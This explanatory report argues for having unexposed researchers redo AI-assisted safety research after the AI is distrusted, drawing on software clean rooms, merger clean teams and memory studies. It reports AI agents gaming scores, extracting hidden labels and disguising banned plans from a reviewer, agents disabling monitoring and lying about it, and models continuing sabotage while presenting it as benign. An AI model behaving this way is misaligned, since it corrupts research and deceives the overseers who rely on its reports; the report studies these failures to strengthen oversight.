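# Clean-room re-derivation: redoing AI-assisted safety research with people who never saw the AI's work

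## The problem: safety conclusions reached with an AI that is no longer trusted

Clean-room re-derivation is a proposed way to salvage research after an AI system that helped with it turns out to be dishonest or unreliable. People who have never seen the system's output work out the answer to the original question again. The name comes from software, where firms cloning a protected program kept the clone's programmers away from the original code. Merging companies use a related arrangement for sensitive data. This report is about redoing AI safety research, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend and finding out whether they do.

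### What safety research produces, and how much of it AI does

Safety research produces training methods, which change a model so that, for example, it lies less or refuses dangerous requests more often. It also produces tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, while an audit is looser, with one model playing a difficult user over several turns and a model grading the replies. Researchers also write arguments that a particular model is safe enough to use, and these rely on the tests and training methods. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes all three kinds of work on its *Alignment Science Blog*, including an auditing tool named Petri and a 2025 report concluding that the risk of sabotage by its deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. An argument that a model is safe can depend on a false result about a training method, even when the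 argument is several steps removed from the experiment.

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision, now do a good deal of this work. The published figures cover all AI research at the companies, not safety alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent labour for every day of human labour. People still set the priorities, and a person had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Agents need less help on shorter tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads'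 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

### Two studies of automated safety researchers

For safety research, two Anthropic studies from 2026 give the most detail. In the April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels training examples, getting some of them wrong, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is to stop the weak model's mistakes from holding the stronger one back. This problem stands in for a future in which humans must supervise AI systems smarter than they are.

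The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. Let W be the weak teacher's accuracy, C the student's accuracy after training on correct labels, and S its accuracy after training on the teacher's labels. Then PGR = (S − W) / (C − W). For example, if W is 60%, C is 80% and S is 70%, the PGR is 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers to judge which of two chat replies people prefer, and scored 0.23. The nine agents, sharing findings and code through a forum, scored 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents because they could submit answers to the scoring server without limit, and Wen and colleagues conceded that the agents could in effect tune their methods to the test set.

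Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, on new kinds of task, the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspected that their crude way of eliciting the model's preferences might be partly responsible. They also thought that the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the data and models on which the agents found them, which is the more worrying explanation for anyone planning to build on such ideas.

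The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the student to give that answer and ignore the teacher. Others extracted the correct labels from the scoring server by changing a single answer, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

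The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had a wider subject and tighter rules. It covered ten known faults in AI models, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write a short paper describing it before seeing any result, train a small open model for about half an hour, and hand the trained model to a separate evaluator. The agents never saw the test questions, and one benchmark per fault was hidden from them entirely.

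Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on even one scored zero overall. They excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The leading method for every fault also raised the score on the hidden benchmark, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

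For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the humans had one attempt each and could not revise after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues were right not to call this a direct comparison. Anthropic's most striking figures, 85% of the deception gap closed by agents and 20% by humans, compare the agents' best methods with the average of six human proposals. Anthropic put the agents' lead over the best human proposal at 20%.

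An appendix to the blog version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* shows that the trained models' instruction-following scores fell on all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the check could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points, so it ruled out little beyond a large decline.

Of 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating, but none of the cheating attempts became a reported result. In 26 cases an agent re-ran an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In 10 it built training data to imitate the benchmark, and in 8 it disguised a banned plan to try to get it past the reviewer (some cases count twice). One agent wrote in its reasoning that it could defend its data "as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough.

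That is only partly reassuring. The agents, the reviewer they tried to fool, and the monitor that later looked for cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8, so the 2.4% figure is Claude's count of its own cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.6 surveyed the literature at the start and ran and graded the Petri audits at the end. If Anthropic stopped trusting these models, it would lose confidence in much of the checking as well as the methods.

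The work is also moving closer to real products. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 devise training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the resulting model closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version, which had gone through full alignment training. Once a laboratory trains its next model on an AI's findings, a false finding can affect that model as well as the research paper.

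### What could end the trust

A laboratory might stop trusting its AI after catching it inventing data, discovering that training had given it a hidden aim, or finding too many errors in its work. Related behavior has already been reported outside research. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had switched off alerts to the security team during a repair job, and that another had removed a monitor from a program and then falsely told the user that it had not. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet and that the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence.

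Tests specifically for research sabotage have been more encouraging. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested four Claude models (Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) in 297 scenarios in which each acted as a research agent inside an AI company. The institute's paper, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, reported no cases of unprompted sabotage.

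The institute also gave the models a task in which sabotage was already under way. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued after earlier reasoning about sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage privately and presented the work as benign. All four models could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, so it is unclear whether they behave the same way when nobody is testing them. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, which did the research in the August study, are newer than all four.

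With the models tested so far, safety research seems more likely to go wrong because an AI cuts corners for a better score than because it deliberately sabotages the work, since agents in both Anthropic studies cut corners this way. An inflated number misleads the laboratory relying on it whatever the AI's motive, but the motive affects where to look for errors. An AI that chases scores will mostly corrupt work that is scored, while a saboteur could target work that nobody checks.

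### Method M, and four ways to respond

Suppose an AI reports that training method M cuts a model's deceptive answers from 20% to 4%, and that M also works on larger models. The laboratory uses M to train its next model and cites M in its argument that this model is safe. Later the laboratory finds that the AI falsified results in another project, though nobody has caught it falsifying anything about M.

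The size of the effect is plausible. M closes 80% of the gap to perfect honesty (16 of 20 percentage points), which is close to what the August agents achieved on deception.

The discovery removes a reason to believe that M works, but it does not show that M fails. How much confidence in M should remain depends on how much of the evidence came from the AI alone. Misconduct in one project may be weak evidence of misconduct in another, where the pressures and checks are different. But that is less reassuring for an AI than for one human employee among many, because a laboratory typically runs many copies of the same model, as Anthropic did in April, and a tendency to falsify in one copy is probably present in the rest.

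The easiest response is to re-run the AI's code with the same data and settings and see whether the result is 4% again. If it is, the AI did not make the number up. But a re-run would also repeat any faults in the original work, such as test questions that had slipped into the training data or a scoring program that counted evasive answers as honest.

An audit could catch the leaked questions without repeating the research. Auditors read the code, the data and the records of how the AI worked, looking for mistakes and signs of tampering. But they might miss the leaked questions, and they start from the AI's own account of what it did and why.

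In re-implementation, the laboratory discards the code and a programmer rebuilds M from a written description, which removes faults in the old code. The short papers that agents had to write in the August study would suit this well, since Chen and colleagues had a monitor reject any paper that left out a detail needed to repeat the run. But M still comes from the AI, and the choice of test and the definition of a deceptive answer may too. If M only teaches a model to avoid the kinds of lie that the test checks for, a faithful new version will do the same and score just as well.

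Re-derivation discards the idea as well. The people doing it are told nothing about M. They get only the question, such as "how can we make this model deceive less, and does the fix last as models grow?", and choose their own methods and tests. They may arrive at M, a different method, or nothing. Re-derivation takes the most work of the four and is the only one designed to keep the AI's reasoning out from start to finish. Unlike the others, it can produce a working replacement for M without showing whether M was sound, which is a problem because the laboratory has already trained a model with M.

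It then matters who does the work. An exposed researcher is anyone who worked with the distrusted AI, or who read its outputs or work built on them. An unexposed researcher has had no known contact with those outputs, direct or indirect, and a clean team is a group of unexposed researchers who redo the work. The line between exposed and unexposed can be hard to draw. Even on the human side of the August comparison, the 28 researchers had to supply their own concepts, but the rules let them use AI assistants to search for papers and write up their ideas.

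There is no known published case of a laboratory redoing research, with or without a clean team, because it had stopped trusting the AI that helped to produce it. Nobody appears to have defended clean-room re-derivation for AI by name either. Laboratories have instead contained the AI. After its agents hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, in 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for deployment, tightened security in its research systems and extended its monitoring. In its account of those measures, OpenAI did not mention reviewing the research that the agents had already helped to produce.

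## The models: software clean rooms and merger clean teams

The closest working models for re-derivation come from companies with legal reasons to keep information from some of their own staff. The best-known software cases date from the 1980s, when computer makers set out to clone IBM's PC.

### Cloning the IBM PC

IBM hurried its Personal Computer to market in 1981 and built it almost entirely from parts and software that anyone could buy. The main exception was the BIOS (basic input/output system), the built-in code that starts the machine and passes instructions between programs and hardware such as the keyboard. Because IBM held the copyright, a rival that wanted its computers to run every IBM PC program had to write its own BIOS that behaved just like IBM's.

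IBM had printed its code in a manual. In the Internet History Podcast's *An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion*, Canion recalled that a few companies copied the code from there and that lawsuits shut them down. Compaq hired intellectual property lawyers and, under their guidance, divided the work between two programmers.

The first programmer read IBM's code and worked out what each piece did. He then wrote a functional specification, which describes what a program has to do without giving the code that does it. For example, a specification might require the BIOS to wait for a keystroke when a program asks for one, and then return its number. He passed the specification to the second programmer, who had never seen IBM's code and wrote new code to match the description.

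The job took nine months. Most makers of IBM-style machines had settled for partial compatibility, but the portable computer Compaq introduced in November 1982 ran all of the IBM PC's software.

Phoenix Technologies used the same division of labor in 1983 and 1984 to write a BIOS that it could license to other manufacturers. History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios* calls the engineers who had read IBM's manuals "contaminated". These engineers wrote the specifications, and "clean" engineers wrote the code.

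Compaq's lawyers warned that anyone who had even glanced at IBM's code could taint the whole project. They were worried about what Compaq could prove, even though nobody memorizes pages of assembly code at a glance. Copyright law forbids copying, but not independently writing the same thing. Direct proof of copying is rare, so a plaintiff usually shows that the defendant had access to the original and that the two works are substantially similar. Even a close match is innocent if the programmer never saw the original, but if he glanced at it, the company has to show how little he took away, and it has no good way to do that.

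The specification is the weak point, because a careless author could describe IBM's code so closely, down to the order of the steps, that the second programmer would reproduce it without having seen it. Later clean rooms therefore have someone check the specification. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), written by a working group on trade secret law, describes a "monitor" who reads the specification before the clean team gets it and sends it back for rewriting until it contains nothing protected. The clean team's questions and the answers can go through the monitor too. A company can also require the specification's authors to trace every item in it to public information or to the company's own earlier records.

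In *Bridgetree v. Red F Marketing*, a 2013 case that the commentary cites, the court ordered the two sides to agree on an independent "gatekeeper" with expertise in source code. This report uses the same word for the person who screens and records whatever passes to a clean team.

### NEC v. Intel: clean-room code as a comparison

In the 1980s a clean room also supplied evidence about code that someone else had already written. Intel's 8086 and 8088 processors used microcode, a low-level program inside the chip that breaks each instruction into steps the circuits can carry out. The 8088 ran the IBM PC. In March 1984 the Japanese company NEC launched two compatible chips, the V20 and V30. *Intel vs NEC* (Babbage, 2023) reports that a PC owner could replace the Intel chip with a V20 and run the same programs 5 to 30% faster.

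NEC had written its own microcode for the new chips, in a different format from Intel's. Intel still told potential customers that the chips infringed its copyright. NEC sued for a ruling that they did not, and Intel countersued.

Intel had considerable evidence for its claim that NEC had copied its microcode. The U.S. District Court's *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp* (1986) names Hiroaki Kaneko as the principal creator of NEC's microcode, and Kaneko had earlier extracted Intel's microcode from its chips and studied it. Compaq's lawyers would have excluded him from the project. The two microcodes also worked around the same hardware bug in the same way. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel vs. NEC*, Intel argued that NEC had written its code suspiciously fast and documented the work poorly. NEC replied that its programmers had little choice because of the hardware.

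By the summer of 1986, NEC's lawyers feared they would lose, so they commissioned replacement microcode. One engineer studied Intel's chips and wrote a specification. The other, Gary Davidian, had written microcode for minicomputers and had never seen Intel's. He worked at home from specifications of NEC's chips, with a software emulator and a set of tests his code had to pass, and he regularly sent questions to NEC's headquarters in Tokyo. NEC gave him six months and a bonus for every day he saved. He finished in 15 days, apart from small adjustments for the real hardware.

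His code resembled Intel's in some of the places where Kaneko's did. NEC had commissioned the code as a backup, but could now also use it as evidence that such similarities could arise without copying.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with Bayes' rule, which gives the odds that NEC copied after one has seen the resemblance:

odds after = odds before × P(resemblance if NEC copied) / P(resemblance if NEC worked independently)

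Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of copying are even beforehand and that copying would produce such a resemblance 90% of the time. If independent work would produce it only 10% of the time, the odds become 9 to 1, a 90% probability of copying. Davidian's code was a test of how often independent work would produce the resemblance. If it suggests that independent programmers would write something similar 80% of the time, the odds fall to 9 to 8 and the probability to about 53%. Similarity in the clean-room code helped NEC because a shared solution is weak evidence of copying when the hardware steers every competent programmer toward it.

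NEC and Intel still disagreed about how similar the code was. Tech Monitor reported from the trial that NEC called it very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences. The case had to restart under a new judge, William Gray, after it emerged that the first judge held $80 of Intel stock through an investment club.

In February 1989, Gray ruled in *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp* that microcode can be copyrighted (Gray, 1989). He left the question of how few ways there were to write the microcode for his discussion of infringement. There he called Davidian's code "compelling evidence", Babbage reports, and found that NEC had not infringed. NEC would have won even without that finding, because Gray also ruled that Intel had forfeited its copyright. The Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory* explained that he ruled this way because some of Intel's licensees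 had left the copyright notice off their chips.

The Computer History Museum's *Davidian, Gary oral history, part 1 of 2* (2019) goes too far when it says the clean-room code proved that NEC did not copy. The code removed a reason to think that NEC had copied, but only if Davidian was kept from learning Kaneko's solutions. If the answers from Tokyo had described how Kaneko solved a problem, Davidian's solution would have derived from Kaneko's and been useless as a comparison. Davidian also wrote for NEC's hardware, which shared features with Intel's, including the bug, so some of the resemblance between his code and Intel's came from the hardware. Similarly, a clean team that inherits a laboratory's test questions and scoring programs could agree with the distrusted AI because both used the same materials.

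NEC made a few chips with Davidian's microcode but kept selling the version written by Kaneko, the exposed engineer. The clean room had cleared Kaneko's version, so NEC did not need to replace it.

### Sega v. Accolade: useful but not required

Accolade made games for Sega's Genesis console without a license. Its engineers bought Sega's games and disassembled them, turning the machine-readable code back into a form people can read, to learn what the console required of a game cartridge. They then wrote their own code from what they had learned, with no separation between the people who read Sega's code and the people who wrote Accolade's.

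In April 1992 a trial judge, Barbara Caulfield, ruled that the copies Accolade made while disassembling were infringing. She wrote that the company could instead have "programmed in a 'clean room'". Koball, in *Sega Decision Challenge*, pointed out that the first team in the usual clean room also disassembles the original, so under her reasoning that alternative would have infringed too. The first team can't always avoid disassembly, because some programs are too complicated to understand from their inputs and outputs alone.

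The federal appeals court for the region reversed her later that year. Digital Law Online's *Reverse Engineering Of Software* quotes the decision at length. The court held that disassembly is fair use, a permitted form of copying, when it is the only way to access a program's unprotected ideas and functions and there is a legitimate reason for seeking them. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a company could use copyright to monopolize functions it had not patented.

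So Accolade did not need a clean room to read Sega's code legally. But the court left Sega free to argue that the finished games copied protected material, and a record showing that the programmers had never seen Sega's code would have helped Accolade answer that argument.

The Sedona Conference takes much the same view of trade secrets. The law does not generally require a clean room, and having or lacking one does not settle whether a company developed its product independently. Lacking one can still count against a company. In *Adacel v. Adsync* (2020), a Florida court let the plaintiffs' expert point out that the defendant had not used one. A clean room also doesn't help much if information gets through. The chip designer uPI Semiconductor took steps to insulate its new products from earlier misconduct and hired outside firms to redo the designs, but in 2014 an appeals court found these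 measures insufficient because there was evidence of contamination.

This suggests that an AI laboratory should treat a clean room as a way of producing evidence, whose value depends on the records of who saw what. A result from researchers who saw the AI's work can still have value, just as Accolade's games were legal even though they were made without a clean room.

### Merger clean teams

Before two competitors merge, each needs to know about the other's costs, contracts and customers so they can agree on a price for the deal and prepare to combine. But until the deal closes they are separate businesses, and sharing that information could help them coordinate prices. If the deal collapses, each will also have read the plans of a rival it still competes with.

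The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, described the usual precautions in staff guidance from 2018. In one of its examples, the chief executive of a hair transplant company repeatedly exchanged information about price floors, discounting and expansion plans with the head of a firm the company hoped to merge with. The FTC did not challenge the merger, but it brought a case over the exchange, which it said had no legitimate business purpose.

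A clean team lets a company study its rival's data without showing it to people who could misuse it. Staff responsible for pricing, competitive planning or strategy may not join. The law firm WilmerHale describes eligible members as people with no part in day-to-day competitive decisions. Outside lawyers should vet every member, including anyone who joins late, and companies often bring in consultants as well.

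Members see detailed data, but only as much as the deal requires. The seller releases less early on, when many bidders may be looking, and can release more, under tighter controls, as bidders drop out. It should hide customers' names and combine figures where possible, and check whether a bidder could recover the hidden information by comparing documents. Rules for the shared online archive can stop people from downloading or emailing files.

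Executives outside the clean team get only its reports, which combine the sensitive figures and leave out identifying details. Lawyers review each report before it goes out. For instance, the team might read every supply contract at both companies and tell the executives only the total savings the merged firm could expect.

When the bidding ends, everyone who received confidential data must follow the agreed rules for destroying it. The FTC advises making bidders destroy their own analyses of the data too, since a rival's prices are just as useful in a spreadsheet built from them. People can't be made to forget what they read, which is one reason to choose clean team members whose jobs give them little use for it.

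The FTC considers enforcing these rules as important as writing them. If lawyers find an improper exchange, they should stop it immediately and determine how much information was shared and how the recipients used it. A laboratory would have to do the same if it discovered that a member of its clean team had read the distrusted AI's work.

### Two opposite meanings of "clean"

A software clean team is clean because it has not seen the sensitive material, whereas a merger clean team sees it but is clean because its members have no business decisions to make with it. In this report, "clean team" on its own always means the software kind.

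Safety research would need both kinds of wall. With method M, the distrusted AI's reported remedy for deception, people who have never heard of M would work on the question again, as in a software clean room. But somebody also has to read the AI's outputs, if only to find out which conclusions relied on the AI and whether the laboratory has already used M to train a model. Somebody also has to write the brief that tells the clean team what to work on.

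Those readers are like a merger clean team. The laboratory could let them read everything but bar them from choosing the new methods and tests. They could, for example, tell the laboratory's leaders that the safety argument for the current model rests on two of the AI's findings about deception. Before anyone else saw their report, a gatekeeper could check that it did not explain how M worked.

Some exposed people may be too useful to leave out. When a software project cannot do without such an employee's skills, the Sedona Conference suggests limiting that person to work unrelated to the protected information, to general guidance about what the product should do, or to accepting or rejecting the finished result. The last option would be risky for M. An exposed researcher who expects M to be the answer might reject a sound alternative because it doesn't look like M.

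### Where the analogies break

Copyright protects how a programmer wrote something but not the underlying ideas or functions, so Compaq's first programmer could study the BIOS and pass on everything it did. With a distrusted AI, the laboratory is worried about the ideas themselves, and giving the clean team a faithful specification of M would expose it to those ideas. Re-derivation therefore needs a brief that leaves out far more than the specification Compaq used for its re-implementation.

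Trade secret law is a closer match because it can protect the information itself, however it is worded. The Sedona Conference therefore says that the specification should neither contain protected information nor derive from it. Its commentary also allows a clean team to use AI tools if they were not trained on the protected information. A laboratory would likewise have to check any AI assistant it gave its clean team, since the assistant might have been trained on the distrusted AI's papers.

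A laboratory has better reason than Compaq had to be strict about even a glance at the original work. Compaq's warning was a precaution against an argument in court, since a glance would hardly have let anyone rewrite IBM's code from memory. But a research idea can fit in a sentence, so someone who overhears "train it on examples of models admitting mistakes, that fixed the deception problem" has learned both the method and the claim that it works.

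The most important difference is that IBM's BIOS was known to work, while nobody knows whether M does. Compaq's programmers could run IBM's software on their own machine and see whether it behaved properly, and Davidian could finish in 15 days partly because he could use a set of tests to tell when he was done. A good clone even had to reproduce any oddity in IBM's code that programs relied on. A clean team that set out to match M's reported 4% would be assuming that the distrusted AI's claim was correct.

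This also limits what a laboratory can borrow from NEC v. Intel. Davidian's code helped NEC because the court wanted to know whether Kaneko had copied, and hardware constraints were an innocent explanation for the resemblance. If an unexposed team came up with M by itself, that would suggest that M is a natural idea for someone working on the problem, but M could still be wrong.

A weakness of the merger model is its assumption that the data are accurate and that the danger lies in who uses them. Averaging a rival's prices hides what any one customer pays, so the average is safer to pass on than the figures behind it. If an AI invented some of its results, though, averaging them does not make them safer to pass on. A report that "four of the five methods worked" omits the details but still passes on the claim that may be false.

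A lawyer checking a merger report also knows roughly what to look for, such as a customer's name or a price, but a gatekeeper checking a brief has to notice when the wording of a question subtly favors the distrusted AI's answer. For example, "How can we train models to admit their mistakes more often?" presupposes a remedy, while "How can we make this model deceive less?" leaves the remedy open.

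## The case for using only unexposed researchers, and how it would be done

Studies of memory, peer review and automated research supply most of the parts for an argument that only unexposed researchers should redo a distrusted AI's work. In its strongest form it would run roughly like this:

1. People who worked with the distrusted AI cannot reliably tell which of their ideas came from it.
2. The damage may lie in what the AI led people to ask, to measure or to leave untested, and then every line of the work can look fine.
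3. People who check research mostly find the kinds of error they think to look for.
4. A record showing that a team had no contact with the AI is evidence that outsiders can inspect. A researcher's promise to set the AI's ideas aside is not.

When a safety decision depends on a conclusion an AI helped reach, people who never had contact with the AI should start from the original question, work out the answer again, and document their separation from the AI.

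The case for using only unexposed researchers depends on the claim about memory. Hidden errors and weak checking are reasons to start over, but they don't determine who should do it. Someone who thinks researchers can tell the AI's ideas from their own could accept everything else on the list and still let the original staff redo the work.

### Forgetting where an idea came from

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people for short ideas about problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then for a sentence developing each idea. A chatbot helped with half the ideas and half the sentences. About a week later, the participants saw their sentences again and said whether the idea behind each one had been their own.

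When participants had done everything themselves, they were right about 92% of the time. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, they were right 38% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. When the chatbot had done both, they were right 79% of the time. The confusion is worst when people put an AI's idea into their own words, which is roughly what a researcher does with an AI's suggestion. The participants also overestimated how accurate their memories were.

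Psychologists had seen something similar with human sources. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* summarizes a 2007 experiment by Stark and colleagues, in which people who had improved someone else's idea were later more likely to claim it as their own, even when asked directly where it came from. Merely imagining the idea did not have this effect. People can also miss the influence as it happens. Most participants in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* did not realize that an AI's suggestions were slanted or had affected them.

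Zindulka's participants were online volunteers with three-word ideas they had little reason to care about. A researcher who has spent two months on method M will surely remember that it came from the AI, and can check the logs if not. Forgetting the source is more plausible for small things, like a habit of counting a vague answer as an honest one. Researchers are unlikely to check the logs for these because they don't think of them as ideas.

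### Errors that don't show in the work

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI-assisted safety research could go badly wrong even if the AI means no harm. They are concerned with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where there is no clear standard of success and human judgment is systematically flawed.

Deciding what to measure is one of these tasks. Researchers can't safely test an advanced model by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests and then have to judge how informative those are. Another task is adding up the evidence. Ten papers might each be sound but all rest on the same unproven theory of how models behave, and anyone who counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence in a safety argument will be far too confident in its conclusion. Somebody also has to decide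 which lines of research deserve the effort, and an AI could steer people away from a topic without producing a faulty paper that others could catch.

If an AI designs a flawed measure, such as a test for deception, every later project that tries to improve scores on it inherits the flaw. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI errors to be unusually hard to spot, because training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the rest.

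*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a case in which a proof checker accepted a formal theorem in kinetic theory. A human reviewer then noticed that one class of objects in the theorem contained only the zero function, which made the theorem true but nearly trivial. The checker could not catch this because it tests whether the proof is valid, not whether the theorem is worth proving.

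Bowkis and colleagues want better-trained agents and do not propose clean teams. They say that humans fail at fuzzy tasks too, so a clean team would make mistakes, at best different ones. Part of their argument is also a forecast. They expect agents to invent their own measures only as automation goes further, whereas the agents in Anthropic's April study were trying to improve a score that humans had devised.

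Reviewers who check research miss many errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study in which a journal invited 607 reviewers to read reports of medical trials containing nine major planted errors. They found 2.6 on average. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that reviewers in studies of this kind found a quarter to a third of the errors, and that training them helped little. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), people looking for deliberate sabotage in AI safety experiments fully identified only 17% of the planted faults.

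Those figures show that reviewers miss most errors, but not specifically that they miss the ones they never thought of. The closest evidence on that is in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026). Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI review systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. In one case Litvak had removed a paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that some might be unreported. Litvak only spot-checked the scoring and did not test human reviewers, but the pattern makes sense, because it is easier to question a wrong number on the page than to notice that an experiment is missing.

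The claim about records has more support in law than in science. In its guidance on mergers, the FTC warns that it may open a separate investigation if its staff find signs that companies broke their own clean-team rules. Written rules give an outsider something to check conduct against, but a record of separation cannot show whether the separated team was competent.

### Who counts as exposed

Two free-software projects have had to decide how much exposure to allow. ReactOS is an operating system meant to run Windows programs, and some of its developers had seen leaked Windows source code. In January 2006, Steven Edwards announced on the developers' mailing list that the project would audit all of its code and rewrite whatever had not come from a two-person clean room like Compaq's. He thought it could take years.

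Four developers had privately told ReactOS which parts of the leaked code they had seen. ReactOS barred them from working on the matching parts of its own system but let them work on the rest. Another developer, Robert Shearman, wanted to ban them altogether because there was no record of what they had actually read. Edwards admitted that a lawyer had in effect recommended a ban too, but he didn't want to tell a 15-year-old who had once downloaded the wrong file that he could never write free software.

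Wine, which runs Windows programs on other operating systems, is stricter. According to its developer FAQ, Wine turns away anyone who has seen Windows source code, except that people who have seen only certain add-on components may work on other things if they disclose this publicly on the mailing list. Wine also keeps out work built on the original. Its *Clean Room Guidelines* tell contributors not to look at ReactOS code, "not even header files", because ReactOS developers wrote much of it using methods that Wine does not accept.

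An AI laboratory could draw the line in similar places. The three rules here are one way to do it:

| Contact with the distrusted AI | Strict rule | Moderate rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with it | Out | Out | Out |
| Read its reports or code | Out | Out for topics they read about | In |
| Read work built on its reports or code | Out | Out for topics they read about | In |
| Works beside exposed researchers | Out | In, with a written declaration | In |
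| No known contact | In | In | In |

The argument about memory favors the strict rule, since a declaration is only as reliable as the signer's memory. Unlike ReactOS, a laboratory probably has logs of who asked the AI what and who opened which report, but they won't include what people told each other in person.

The moderate rule is harder to apply to research than it was to ReactOS. Windows comes in named parts, so "stay away from this file" is a clear instruction, but research doesn't divide up so neatly. A trick for making models less deceptive might also make them less sycophantic, and someone who read about it in work on deception could easily use it in work on sycophancy.

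At a company where AI agents already do more hours of research than people, the strict rule would exclude nearly the whole research staff, so the clean team would have to come from outside the company.

### Three kinds of brief

How much exposure matters also depends on what the laboratory will tell the team anyway. The brief could contain only the question, the question and a short statement of M, or a full description of what the AI did, without its code.

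| Brief | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | Better methods the AI overlooked, weak tests, gaps in the evidence | A badly chosen question, and any fault in M if the team never tries M |
| Question plus method | Scoring errors, leaked test questions, gains that appear only on the AI's test | A poor choice of method, since the team tries the one it gets |
| Full description | Invented results, bugs in the code, missing details | Bad tests and definitions, which the team copies |

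Giving a team the full description has the best-documented precedent. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to rebuild the methods of 255 papers without using the authors' code. He excluded any paper whose code he had seen before he succeeded, and any written by colleagues, advisers or close friends, because he would have known too much about how they worked. He was allowed to read the papers themselves, since he was working from their descriptions. By the same logic, a researcher who has read the AI's report on M but not its code could join a team that will get the full description, but not one that will get only the question.

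The same team can work through all three, as long as it starts with the question and finishes each stage before it learns more. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a similar practice in forensic science, Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded, in which a handwriting expert studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. *Biased and Biasing* points out that even information an examiner needs can cause bias, so the order in which the examiner receives it matters as well as the content. The FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on this kind of order after it wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield, an error in which the official review found circular reasoning.

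The drawback is that a team that has spent months on its own method may not be inclined to give M a fair trial. A second clean team could test M instead, but that would take twice as many people.

### The protocol, applied to method M

The procedure below was put together for this report from the practices already described. The gatekeeper and the split between readers and writers come from software clean rooms, the vetting and the controls on files come from mergers, and the order of disclosure comes from forensics. The numbers are invented to make the fault easy to see.

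Once the laboratory stops trusting the AI, it freezes everything the AI produced, including reports, code, data, trained models and logs. It seals a copy so that nobody can alter the evidence unnoticed. It also removes the originals from shared drives and blocks its other AI assistants from accessing them, since they might quote the material to the clean team. Merging companies eventually destroy such files, but the laboratory will need them to compare with the clean team's results.

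A few exposed researchers, who have no say in the new methods or tests, then read the material and list the conclusions that depend on it. Their list includes M's reported drop from 20% to 4%, its reported success on larger models, and the part of the safety argument that cites both. They also find that the AI wrote the deception test and that the laboratory has since used it to judge two other methods. They add those two methods to the list, even though humans invented them.

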